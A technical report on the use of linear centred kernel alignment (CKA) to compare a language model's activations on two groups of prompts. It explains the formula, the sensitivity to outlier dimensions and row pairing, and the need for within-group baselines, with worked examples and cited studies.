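# Linear CKA for Comparing a Network's Representations of Two Groups of Inputs, and the Need for Within-Group Baselines

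## What does it mean to compare a network's activations on two groups of inputs?

Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) measures how similar two sets of neural-network activations are, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing two networks, or two layers of one network, on the same inputs. Researchers have since also used it to compare one network's activations on two different groups of inputs, usually to find out whether the network treats the groups differently. They may then take a low score as evidence that it does. This report examines how well the score supports that conclusion, which depends on more than the score itself, including exactly what the researcher recorded from the network.

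### Activations and the representation matrix

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The model's layers then update these vectors in sequence. The vector at a given layer and token position is the activation at that point. "Activations" and "representations" mean the same thing here, as they do in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

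In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that each token position has its own stream. Attention, one of the two parts of a layer, moves information between positions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. None of its coordinate axes is special, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space along with the weights that interact with it would not change the model's behavior. A comparison of activations should therefore give the same answer before and after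 a rotation, and linear CKA does.

Attention in these models uses only the current position and earlier ones, so the last token of a prompt is the only position whose activation can depend on the entire prompt. This makes it a natural place to record. Alternatively, averaging the activations over all positions also gives one vector per prompt.

The recorded activation vectors go into a representation matrix, which has one row per observation and one column per activation dimension. An observation can be an input, a token or a layer, and the researcher's choice determines what a similarity score computed from the matrix measures.

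As a running example, suppose a language model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. A researcher has 50 prompts that are arithmetic word problems (group A) and 50 that are moral dilemmas (group B). She runs all 100 prompts through the model and records the activation at the last token after layer 20. Each group gives a representation matrix with 50 rows and 4,096 columns.

### Activation trajectories

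A matrix of this kind records activations at only one layer. A researcher who suspects that the model works through moral dilemmas differently may care more about how the computation unfolds. She then needs an activation trajectory, which is the sequence of activation vectors that one input produces across layers or token positions.

A trajectory across layers is the sequence of vectors for one token, from the first layer of the network to the last. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) tracks a target word this way in two sentences, one that uses it literally and one that uses it metaphorically. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) instead tracks the average over the prompt's tokens at every layer. In the running example, each prompt's trajectory has 33 rows, one for the initial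 embedding and one for each of the 32 layers.

A trajectory across tokens tracks the activations at one layer through the text. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) records the hidden state at a given layer for every generated token, up to 15,000 tokens. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) stacks the final layer's hidden states into a matrix with one row per token, starting at the last token of the prompt. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) keeps only the activation just before each marked step of the model's reasoning, so each row represents a step.

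Within one model, all trajectories across layers have the same number of rows, and layer 12 for one prompt has an obvious counterpart in layer 12 for another. Trajectories across tokens vary in length with the text, and the fortieth token of one answer has no particular counterpart in a different answer. However, neighbouring rows in a trajectory across layers tend to resemble each other whatever the prompt is about, because each layer adds to what is already in the residual stream and the rows therefore share most of their terms.

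### Averages, separability and geometry

In the example, the researcher wants to know whether the model processes arithmetic problems and moral dilemmas differently. Cross-group similarity is the CKA score between activations from group A and activations from group B. If she has a rule for matching prompts in A with prompts in B, she can compute one score per layer from the two 50-row matrices. Or she can treat each prompt's trajectory as a matrix, compare every trajectory in A with every trajectory in B, and average the 2,500 scores.

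The question "Are the groups different inside the model?" can mean at least three things, so she has to know which one each number measures before she interprets it.

It can mean measuring how far apart the groups lie in activation space. A researcher can take the length of the difference between the groups' mean vectors, or compare distances between groups with distances within them. Pandey and colleagues did the latter for prompts about animals, vehicles and emotions. At each layer, they subtracted the mean distance among members of a category from the mean distance between members and outsiders. The difference peaked at 0.41 to 0.58 across three model families, in the middle to late layers, so prompts of one category were closer on average to each other than to the rest.

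It can also mean that a linear probe can separate the groups. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations, in this case membership of group A or group B, by finding a flat boundary with one group on each side. In the example, with 100 points in 4,096 dimensions, some boundary will almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if the researcher assigns the labels at random. Accuracy on those prompts is therefore uninformative, and the researcher needs to test the probe on prompts that were not used to train it. High accuracy on the new prompts shows only that the groups differ consistently in some direction, which the model may or may not use.

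The two groups can also differ in their internal geometry, meaning the pattern of similarities among each group's own members. For example, if the model places word problems about speed close together and far from those about money, we can check whether moral dilemmas form an analogous pattern. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that express the same abstract rules in two vocabularies with no words in common, and takes high CKA as a sign that the rules, rather than the words, organise the activations. (Its main curve uses a non-linear version of CKA.) If the rows are layers instead of prompts, the geometry is that of a single prompt's path through the model, meaning which layers resemble which others as the model processes it.

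CKA compares only the groups' geometry. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between two centred tables of inner products, one computed entirely within A and the other entirely within B. It never compares a vector from A directly with a vector from B, so it cannot measure the distance between the groups. Centring removes any remaining information about each group's location. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, say its purpose is to remove the influence of mean offsets.

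Two groups can differ in where their points lie without differing in how those points are arranged relative to one another, and the reverse is also possible. Two toy examples with four prompts per group and two activation dimensions show this. In the first, group B is a copy of group A moved ten units to the right, a distance much larger than the spread of either group. The averages differ by ten units and a probe separates the groups without error, yet CKA is exactly 1. In the second, group A has two points at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0), and group B has points at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Both averages are at the origin and no straight line separates the groups, but CKA is 0.71 when the rows are matched in the order given.

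For trajectories, the rows are layers, so centring subtracts each prompt's average over the layers. This removes any offset between arithmetic problems and moral dilemmas that is constant across layers. An offset that grows with depth changes the shape of the trajectory and can still affect the score.

The distinction matters in real models too. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 language models on 100 queries, each preceded by one of 20 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text) or by none. For each query, they used linear CKA to compare its tokens' activations with and without the system prompt. In 14 of the models, they also trained a probe to classify system prompts into five categories, such as persona, output format or safety. The probe was right more than 85% of the time at every layer and 97.8% on average, against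 a chance rate of 21%. CKA ranged from 0.88 to 1.0 and dropped only at some layers. For safety instructions, it stayed close to 1 almost throughout.

Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode a safety instruction at every layer without restructuring their computation in response, so that the instruction is "seen" but not deeply "acted upon". The evidence that the models encode the instruction is good, though detecting it was easy because the probe was applied to the difference between activations with and without the system prompt, so variation between queries did not interfere. CKA cannot establish that the instruction is not deeply acted upon. If the instruction added the same vector to every token's activation, a probe could detect it perfectly and CKA would stay at 1, but the model's behavior could still change. Usama and Chang themselves cite a finding by Arditi and colleagues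 that refusal depends on a single direction in activation space, a mechanism that could act through such a constant shift.

### From the same inputs to different inputs

Kornblith and colleagues defined the problem for two matrices of activations "for the same n examples". They wanted to know, among other things, whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar representations, and which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another. Comparing individual neurons doesn't work, because two networks may differ in width and a given neuron may respond to different things in each. They therefore measured the similarity between every two examples within each network, then compared the two resulting patterns. The score is high if the same examples are close together in both networks and the same examples are far apart.

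CKA is still usually used to compare different networks on the same inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives the same problems to 14 language models and averages CKA over the 91 possible pairs of models. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review covering cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, notes that such comparisons typically present the same stimuli to both systems. Even here the result is coarse, and *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which compares models trained from different random seeds, cautions that CKA does not by itself identify which features the models share.

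Comparing two groups of inputs reverses this design by holding the network constant and varying the inputs, which changes what the score means. In the original design, a network compared with itself on the same inputs scores exactly 1, so any lower score reflects a difference between networks. That reference point is lost when the inputs differ. Two sets of 25 arithmetic problems, both drawn from group A, will not score 1 against each other, even though we would not say the model handles them differently. A cross-group score of 0.6 between arithmetic and moral dilemmas may therefore be low, or it may be what any two sets of prompts would score.

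*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) rejects comparing a video-game-playing network's activations on its training levels with its activations on new levels, because the two sets of levels have "no valid pairing". CKA sums over matched rows, so the paper requires row i to be the same input in both matrices. This objection rules out the comparison when the rows are unrelated inputs in arbitrary order. It is weaker when the design pairs the inputs, as when both groups express the same rule in different vocabularies, or when the rows are layers of one network.

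Researchers nonetheless draw conclusions from comparisons across inputs. In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that take audio input. The first turn of each dialogue contained a background sound such as rain, and a later question asked which sound it was. One model's accuracy fell from 0.70 when the question came immediately to 0.56 in dialogues of 16 turns. To find out why, they compared the hidden states of failed long dialogues with those of successful long dialogues and of short ones, matched by class of sound. In layers 6 to 20, the failed trials were more similar to the short dialogues than to the successful long ones, by 0.054 to 0.067 on the CKA scale. Xiao and colleagues infer that on failed trials the model partly falls back on the processing it uses for short dialogues.

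They had good reason to look for an explanation other than lost information. In the longest dialogues, a linear probe at layer 25 still identified the sound on 48% of failed trials, where guessing would give 10%. But their CKA evidence for a different route through the network is a gap of about 0.06 between scores for different sets of dialogues. Whether that gap is large depends on how much the score varies between two sets of failed trials, or between two sets of successful ones.

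In the running example, the corresponding inference has two steps. The first goes from a low cross-group score between arithmetic problems and moral dilemmas to the conclusion that the two groups have different geometry. This assumes that the score is low compared with what two groups of the same kind would get, and that the rows of the two activation matrices correspond in some meaningful way. The second step goes from different geometry to the conclusion that the model handles the two groups with different internal structure, meaning different features or computations. This assumes that a model using the same features and computations for both groups would arrange their activations in the same pattern.

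## How is linear CKA computed, and what dominates the score?

Linear CKA reduces two large tables of activations to one number, using arithmetic simple enough to follow by hand. Some features of the activations affect that number far more than others, and a researcher needs to know which ones before reading a low score as different geometry or a high score as the same geometry.

### The computation

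Linear CKA takes two representation matrices, X and Y, whose rows are paired in order. In the running example, X could hold the representations of the 50 arithmetic problems and Y those of the 50 moral dilemmas.

She first centres each column by subtracting its mean, which moves each group's average to the origin. She then forms a Gram matrix for each group, which is a 50 by 50 table of the inner products between every two rows. An entry is positive if the two prompts lie in similar directions from their group's average, and negative if they lie in opposite directions. The Gram matrices are XX' and YY', where the prime marks the transpose (the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged).

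Next she multiplies each entry of XX' by the corresponding entry of YY' and adds up the products. The sum is large if prompts that are close together in one group have partners that are close together in the other. Finally, she divides the sum by the Frobenius norms of both Gram matrices. The Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices, treated as two lists of numbers.

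Most papers write the same quantity in terms of columns instead of rows:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y'X‖² / (‖X'X‖ ‖Y'Y‖)

Y'X is a table with one entry for each pairing of a dimension of Y with a dimension of X. Each entry measures how much the two dimensions vary together over the matched rows. Usama and Chang use this form in their study of system prompts.

The row form and the column form can be shown to agree using the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying two symmetric matrices entry by entry and summing the results gives the trace of their product, so the numerator of the row form is tr(XX'YY'). Moving the last factor to the front doesn't change a trace, so this equals tr(Y'XX'Y). That is the trace of Y'X times its own transpose, which is the sum of the squared entries of Y'X, or ‖Y'X‖². Replacing Y with X shows that ‖XX'‖ equals ‖X'X‖, so the denominators agree too.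 The two forms differ only in how much computation they need. With 50 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the row form uses 50 by 50 matrices and the column form uses 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. With 15,000 tokens as rows, the column form uses the smaller matrices.

The score cannot be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares, and it cannot exceed 1 because it is a cosine. It equals 1 only if one centred Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

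The centring step came from *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012), which sought to measure how well a table of similarities between data points matches the points' labels. In the paper's simplest example, every point labelled −1 lies at (−1, 0) and every point labelled +1 lies at (1, 0), so the match should be perfect. Adding 1 to every inner product doesn't change how the points are arranged, but it lowered the uncentred score to 0.71 when the two labels were equally common. The centred score was 1 for any mixture of the two labels.

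### The same four points in a different order

A small example shows how much the score depends on which rows are paired. Let X have the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Let Y have the same rows in the order (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1). Every column has a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing.

X'X and Y'Y both have 2 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere. Each has a Frobenius norm of √8, so the denominator is 8. Y'X has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose squared entries sum to 4. The score is 4/8 = 0.5, even though the two sets of points are identical.

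In X, rows 1 and 2 are opposite each other, as are rows 3 and 4, while in Y the opposite pairs are rows 1 and 3 and rows 2 and 4. No pair of different rows has a non-zero inner product in both X and Y, so the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrices add nothing to the numerator, which accounts for the missing half of the score. The numerator of 4 comes entirely from the diagonals, which hold each point's inner product with itself. Those entries are positive however badly the rows match, which is one reason small samples push the score up.

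If the researcher reorders the rows of Y so that its opposite pairs coincide with those of X, the score rises to 1. CKA therefore measures whether two groups form clouds of the same shape with matched rows in corresponding places, not just whether the shapes are the same.

### Why high-variance directions dominate

We can split any centred representation matrix into principal components, which are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the rows vary along them. Each component of X has an eigenvalue λᵢ, which is proportional to the variance along it. It also has a vector uᵢ of length 1 with one entry per row, which gives the rows' relative positions along that direction. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the corresponding quantities for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

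CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

The term (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is the squared correlation, over the matched rows, between positions along component i of X and positions along component j of Y. CKA sums these squared correlations over every pair of components, weighting each by the product of the two eigenvalues. If two components each have a tenth of the variance of the leading ones, a perfect correlation between them adds a hundredth as much to the sum as a perfect correlation between the leading ones.

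Suppose each group has one component with an eigenvalue of 90 and ten components with an eigenvalue of 1, so the leading component carries 90% of the variance. If the leading components correlate perfectly over the matched prompts and the other ten are unrelated, the score is 8,100/8,110, or 0.999. If instead the ten small components correlate perfectly and the leading ones are unrelated, the score is 10/8,110, or 0.001.

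When one component is this dominant in both groups, CKA is approximately the squared correlation between two lists of 50 numbers, which are the prompts' scores on each group's leading component. The other 4,095 dimensions have little effect on the score. If the leading component tracked prompt length in both groups, CKA would mostly measure whether the researcher had paired long arithmetic problems with long moral dilemmas.

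### What leaves the score unchanged

Rotating the activations does not change the inner products between rows. For a rotation matrix Q, (XQ)(XQ)' = XQQ'X' = XX', so the Gram matrix and the score stay the same. This holds even if X and Y are rotated differently. Multiplying all of X by one number scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so it doesn't change the score either.

The score therefore does not depend on how a representation is spread over individual dimensions. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures whether two random halves of a representation's dimensions give the same pattern of distances between inputs. Rotating one representation onto its principal components lowered this measure from 0.903 to near zero, but linear CKA between the original and rotated versions was 1.000.

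Invariance to rotation is useful for comparing two networks, because their individual dimensions do not correspond, but within one network it discards information about which directions each group uses. Suppose the arithmetic problems vary only along the first ten dimensions and the moral dilemmas only along the next ten, with matched prompts arranged in the same pattern. The Gram matrices are identical and the score is 1, although the two groups occupy orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions at right angles to each other). A score of 1 is compatible with different mechanisms, because both groups pass through the same later weights, which can respond to one subspace and not the other.

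Centring removes a constant offset between the groups, as in the earlier toy example, but not an offset that affects only part of a group. If half of the moral dilemmas end with an instruction to answer yes or no, and the instruction shifts their activations, the shift remains after centring as a difference within group B and can become one of that group's largest components.

Stretching some directions more than others changes the linear CKA score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that rescaling or duplicating a feature changes its weight in the score. Ten copies of one column multiply that feature's eigenvalue by ten, although a linear probe can extract no more information from ten copies than from one.

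### Why the weighting seemed right in 2019

Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity to variance deliberately. The main alternatives at the time were based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of dimensions in X and Y that correlate best, regardless of how much variance they carry. Such measures give the same result after any invertible linear transformation of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that no measure with this property can distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, apart from degenerate cases, so such a measure would be useless with 50 prompts and 4,096 dimensions.

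They also argued that variance is informative. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components, and in simple cases networks learn along the directions of greatest variance first.

Their main evidence was a layer-matching test. They trained ten copies of a small image-recognition network from different random starting weights, then looked for the layer in one copy that was most similar to each layer in another. A good measure should pick the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's, and 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a variant of CCA that gives more weight to the more important directions. Guessing among the nine layers would be right about 11% of the time.

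This result did much to establish CKA, but its scope was narrow. On Transformers, Kornblith and colleagues found that all the measures did better than chance, and a CCA measure slightly outperformed linear CKA. The test also compared different networks on the same images, where the large components corresponded. We can infer little from it about two groups of inputs in one network, because nobody has established that the directions of greatest variance are the ones that matter in that case.

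### Differences that barely move the score

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested how much of a representation they could delete before CKA detected the change. They took activations from BERT, a 2018 language model with 768 dimensions per layer, and removed principal components one after another, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they compared what remained with the original. Their detection threshold was the average distance between BERT models that differ only in their random seed.

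In the last layer, the CKA distance did not exceed that threshold until 97% of the components were deleted, leaving about 23 of the 768. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. PWCCA crossed its own threshold after about 55% of the components were deleted, when the probe's accuracy was still 75%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best possible rotation, crossed its threshold at about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

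CKA did better when Ding and colleagues varied the depth of the layer instead. CKA distance tracked differences in probe accuracy slightly better than Procrustes (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two tasks, against 0.86 and 0.89) and clearly better than PWCCA. Which measure does best depends on whether the relevant change affects large or small components, which the researcher in the running example does not know in advance. If the model's representations of arithmetic problems and moral dilemmas differ only in small components, that difference could affect its answers considerably and still leave the score near 1.

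### Changes that move the score but not the function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied the opposite failure. They took a centred representation X, copied it, and moved some of the copied points a distance c in one direction, leaving a fraction ρ (at most half) where they were. They then proved that, as c grows, linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

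ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / (mean squared length of all points) × √(participation ratio of X)

The participation ratio measures the effective number of dimensions. It is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and p if it is spread evenly over p directions.

The theorem also covers a single outlier, since moving every point but one has the same effect after centring as moving that one point the other way. In the four-point example, moving one point far away lowers the score between X and its copy from 1 to 0.47. With 50 prompts, a participation ratio of 10 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the average, the limit is about 0.06, so one unusual prompt could make two otherwise identical groups look unrelated.

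Davari and colleagues confirmed this both in theory and on activations. In an image classifier, they moved all the points of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and modified activations fell quickly towards 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the point for just one image out of 10,000 also lowered the score, but only when it moved thousands of units, much further than most realistic outliers would lie.

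They then retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores while preserving its outputs. The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. Accuracy was 85.5% for a version trained to make all its layers similar and 85.4% for one trained to make them dissimilar. Another version, trained so that the grid of CKA scores between its layers resembled a Christmas tree, reached 85.5%. In the version with similar layers, part of one class had moved far away from everything else, much as in the theorem, although the training objective did not specifically require this.

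These manipulations show that the score can fail to reflect the network's function, but not how often this happens. Ordinary training does not optimise for CKA, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications. The theorem is more worrying for comparisons between groups, because outliers and subsets are common in collections of prompts, and a few dilemmas in a different format are enough to form such a subset.

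### Outlier dimensions in language models

In many language models, a handful of dimensions take values far larger than the rest. Researchers call these outlier dimensions, and call the extreme values themselves massive activations. Outlier dimensions matter for CKA because it weights a matched pair of components in proportion to the fourth power of the spread along it. Suppose that one of 4,096 independent dimensions has 50 times the spread of each of the others. It carries 38% of the variance, but with many rows it accounts for more than 99.9% of the sum of squared eigenvalues in CKA's denominator.

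*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training a small language model to imitate a larger one, gives the clearest demonstration. Before this training, the middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B already had a CKA of up to 0.99 on the same tokens, yet the small model solved 24.5% of a set of mathematics problems and the large one 82.9%. The score was also nearly the same for every pairing of middle layers, so it could not be used to identify which layers corresponded, a task CKA had performed well in 2019.

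Yang and colleagues traced the high scores to a few dimensions. In the five models they examined, the largest dimension's mean absolute value was 32 to 83 times that of the median dimension. When they removed the largest 1% of dimensions from each model and recomputed CKA, the best-matching layers moved closer to equal relative depth, and the two models' last layers scored only 0.38.

The severity of this problem varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas activations in Llama-3-8B grew gradually and reached only 30 to 40 in the final layers. In models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance there, while it took hundreds to explain as much in models with gradual growth. Training a model without outliers may be difficult. *Massive Activations Are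 Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outliers reappeared inside it.

A large value affects CKA only if it varies from row to row, because centring removes whatever is constant over the rows. Whether an outlier varies depends on what the researcher recorded. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), outliers in the layers' outputs occur in fixed dimensions, and mainly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They appear in the early layers, persist through the middle ones and shrink towards the end.

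If the rows are tokens, the first token can be an extreme outlier in both matrices, which pushes the score towards 1. If the rows are prompts and the researcher records the last token of each, a mix of prompts that end in a full stop and prompts that don't can distort the score. She can avoid this by giving all 100 prompts the same ending.

If the rows are layers, the outlier's rise and fall with depth can become the main component of the trajectory. Averaging over all of a prompt's tokens makes this more likely. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so if every prompt starts with the same token, that token has the same activations in every prompt. The large rise and fall in its activations then enters every average, and an arithmetic problem and a moral dilemma can score near 1 because of the token they share, whatever their content.

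### The available remedies

The most direct remedy is to delete the outlier dimensions before computing the score. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare GPT-2's activations on clean and corrupted text. They drop from both matrices the five dimensions with the highest variance on the clean text. In a comparison of arithmetic problems with moral dilemmas, neither group is the natural reference, so it would be better to rank the dimensions by their variance on both groups together.

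Deleting dimensions has drawbacks. The cutoff is arbitrary, since Chan and colleagues deleted five dimensions and Yang and colleagues deleted 1% of them (20 or 25 in the models they compared). The score also comes to depend on the coordinate axes, so rotating the representations before the deletion can change it. Finally, the deleted dimensions may be useful to the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer serve to predict frequent words. When Yang and colleagues left out the massive dimensions while training the small model to match the large one's internal states and outputs, the small model's accuracy fell from 55.6% to 45.3%.

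A researcher can also compute CKA separately for the large and small principal components instead of deleting dimensions. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) did this for an image model whose activations had been adjusted to better match people's similarity judgments. On the full activations, and on the ten largest components alone, the adjusted version resembled one fitted to the human judgments without any constraint. On the remaining 758 components, it more closely resembled the original. The usual single score would have shown only the resemblance to the unconstrained version. Splitting the components adds a second arbitrary cutoff, and the estimates are less reliable for the small components, where noise makes up more of the variance.

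Whitening equalises the variances by rescaling the principal components, which turns CKA into a form of CCA. With 50 prompts whose centred activations span all 49 available dimensions, the two whitened Gram matrices are identical whatever the prompts are, so the score is always 1 and the measure is useless. Dividing each original dimension by its own standard deviation is milder and avoids this problem, but it gives a dimension that contains only noise the same weight as any other, and it also makes the score depend on the choice of coordinate axes.

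Recording activations after a normalisation step can also help. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which uses CKA to train compressed language models, avoids activations taken before normalisation because the scale of the residual stream and outliers strongly affect them. Normalisation makes the rows similar in size, so one token's row can no longer be thousands of times larger than the others. It does not necessarily remove an outlier dimension, since a vector that points almost entirely along one axis still does so after rescaling. CKA then also compares the inputs to the next part of the network instead of the residual stream itself.

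Finally, the researcher can report a second measure that weights components differently, such as the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which both Ding et al. and Davari et al. recommend. In the earlier example, where the leading component matched and the ten small ones did not, CKA was 0.999, only 0.1% below its maximum. The squared Procrustes distance for matrices scaled to the same norm would be 0.2, or 10% of its maximum of 2, the same as the share of variance that did not match. This distance still gives large components more weight, though less than CKA does, and like CKA it cannot show whether two groups occupy the same subspace.

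Removing outliers does not guarantee that CKA will track a model's ability. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of the small model and compared each one's last layer with the large model's, leaving out the massive dimensions. The version that solved 5.55 percentage points more of the mathematics problems had a slightly lower CKA, 0.546 against 0.570. Each remedy also leaves choices open, such as how many dimensions to drop. The researcher should make these choices before she sees the cross-group score, because otherwise she can move the result in either direction by changing the cutoff.

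## Which rows can be paired when the two groups contain different inputs?

Linear CKA sums over matched rows, so comparing two groups of inputs requires choosing which row of one matrix goes with which row of the other. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks on the same images, they paired the rows that came from the same image. But 50 arithmetic problems can be paired with 50 moral dilemmas in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, and the score depends on which pairing is used. The earlier four-point example scored 0.5 with one pairing and 1 with another.

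How the researcher pairs rows determines what the score measures. She can match individual prompts by content or class. She can also use stages of processing, such as layer 5, as rows, since every prompt passes through the same layers.

### Matching inputs by content

The closest substitute for identical inputs is the same content in two forms. Suppose a researcher gives the model 50 questions twice, once with an instruction to answer immediately and once with an instruction to reason step by step. In both matrices, row i holds the activations for question i. A high score means that questions with similar activations under one instruction also have similar activations under the other. The score can be 1, for example if changing the instruction adds the same vector to every question's activations.

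This design's weakness is that the two versions share most of their words. If the last token's activation mainly reflects which words the question contains, the score will be high even if the model goes on to process the question differently in the two modes.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* avoids this problem by using two separate vocabularies. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the rule ABBA. Each row is the activation at a sequence's last position, and each layer gets one CKA score. Shared words cannot explain the higher similarity in the middle layers. However, the paper uses only a handful of rules, so many sequences follow each one. Unless each word in one vocabulary has a fixed counterpart in the other, each sequence is paired arbitrarily with one that follows the same rule, and the design is closer to matching by class.

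The arithmetic problems and moral dilemmas in the running example have no content in common, but the researcher could write new prompts that can be paired. She might write 50 short stories and end each one in two ways. "A clinic has 120 doses of a vaccine and 200 patients" could continue with "How many patients will go without?" or "Who should get the vaccine first?" Each story then supplies one row to each group, and the score measures how similarly the model arranges the 50 stories before a calculation and before a moral judgement. A low score would be easier to interpret than one from unrelated prompts, because only the final question differs within each pair. A high score could still come from the shared story text.

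### Matching inputs by class

If inputs have no natural partners, the researcher can pair each one with a randomly chosen input of the same class from the other group. Xiao and colleagues did this in their study of audio models, using ten kinds of background sound as the classes. In one set of pairs, they matched each failed long dialogue with a successful one of the same length. In a second set, they matched it with a successful two-turn dialogue. Each set had up to 80 pairs.

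A high score under this design means that the classes are arranged similarly in both groups, for example with rain close to sea waves and far from car horns. Variation within a class can't contribute more than a chance amount, because the pairing within a class is random. It still enlarges the denominator, which limits how high the score can go.

Suppose that differences between the ten classes produce nine components, variation within classes produces nine more, and all eighteen have an eigenvalue of 1. Suppose also that the class averages have exactly the same geometry in both groups. With many pairs, the score approaches 9/18, or 0.5, and two samples of the same group would score no higher. Halving the within-class variance in one group raises the score to 0.63, although the arrangement of the classes is unchanged.

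This offers another explanation for why, in layers 6 to 20, the failed dialogues scored as more similar to short dialogues than to successful long ones. Short dialogues contain no intermediate turns, so their activations may vary less for reasons unrelated to the sound. The linear probe results also support this explanation. By layer 5, a probe could identify the sound with 50% accuracy in short dialogues, while accuracy for dialogues of 8 or 16 turns was still around 20% up to layer 15. The class of sound therefore stood out more clearly in the short dialogues in many of these layers, and any set of long dialogues, failed or successful, might score higher against them.

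Pairing successful long dialogues with short ones would test this explanation. If the successful long dialogues were also closer to the short ones than to each other, failure would not be the cause of the gap. Xiao and colleagues describe only the two sets of pairs that involve failed dialogues.

The formula in the paper's appendix is also nonstandard. Linear CKA sums the entries of the entrywise product of the two Gram matrices, but the printed formula takes that product's Frobenius norm. With the printed formula, the four-point matrix X from the previous section would score 0.35 against itself instead of 1. This may only be a misprint, but if the code follows it, gaps of 0.054 to 0.067 are not on the usual CKA scale.

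The partners within each class are random, so a researcher should redraw them many times and report how much the score varies. With 80 pairs, part of any small gap may be due to which partners happened to be drawn.

### How close the matches need to be

In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured how much matching by class or topic loses compared with exact matching, using 5,000 photographs and their captions. They used one network to represent the images and another to represent the captions, and averaged each photograph's captions into one vector. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed only which captions went with which image.

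In the main test, each image's captions were replaced with those of a similar image. The replacements were chosen by caption similarity, as measured by a third network not otherwise used in the comparison. In another version, they were chosen only by the kinds of object in the photographs. For comparison, captions were also reassigned at random, either for all the images or for a fifth of them.

| Pairing of images and captions | Linear CKA |
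|---|---|
| Original captions | 0.703 |
| All captions replaced with similar ones | 0.644 |
| All captions replaced, matched by object category only | 0.535 |
| Random replacement for 20% of images | 0.450 |
| Random replacement for all images | 0.009 |

Linear CKA kept 91% of its margin over random pairing when every image had substitute captions instead of its own. The substitutes often described the images incorrectly. Two annotators checked a sample of 400, and Weng and colleagues estimate from their votes that both would reject 61% of the full set. The exact choice of substitutes hardly affected the score, which stayed between 0.642 and 0.645 across 128 alternative pairings that were about equally close and changed at least half of the matches.

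Randomly replacing the captions of a fifth of the images lowered CKA more than giving all the images similar replacements, because CKA's numerator adds up products for every two rows. With 5,000 rows, nearly all of these products involve two different images, and such a product is intact only if both images keep their captions. If 80% of the images keep theirs, 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the products are intact, and 64% of 0.703 is 0.450, which matches the measured score.

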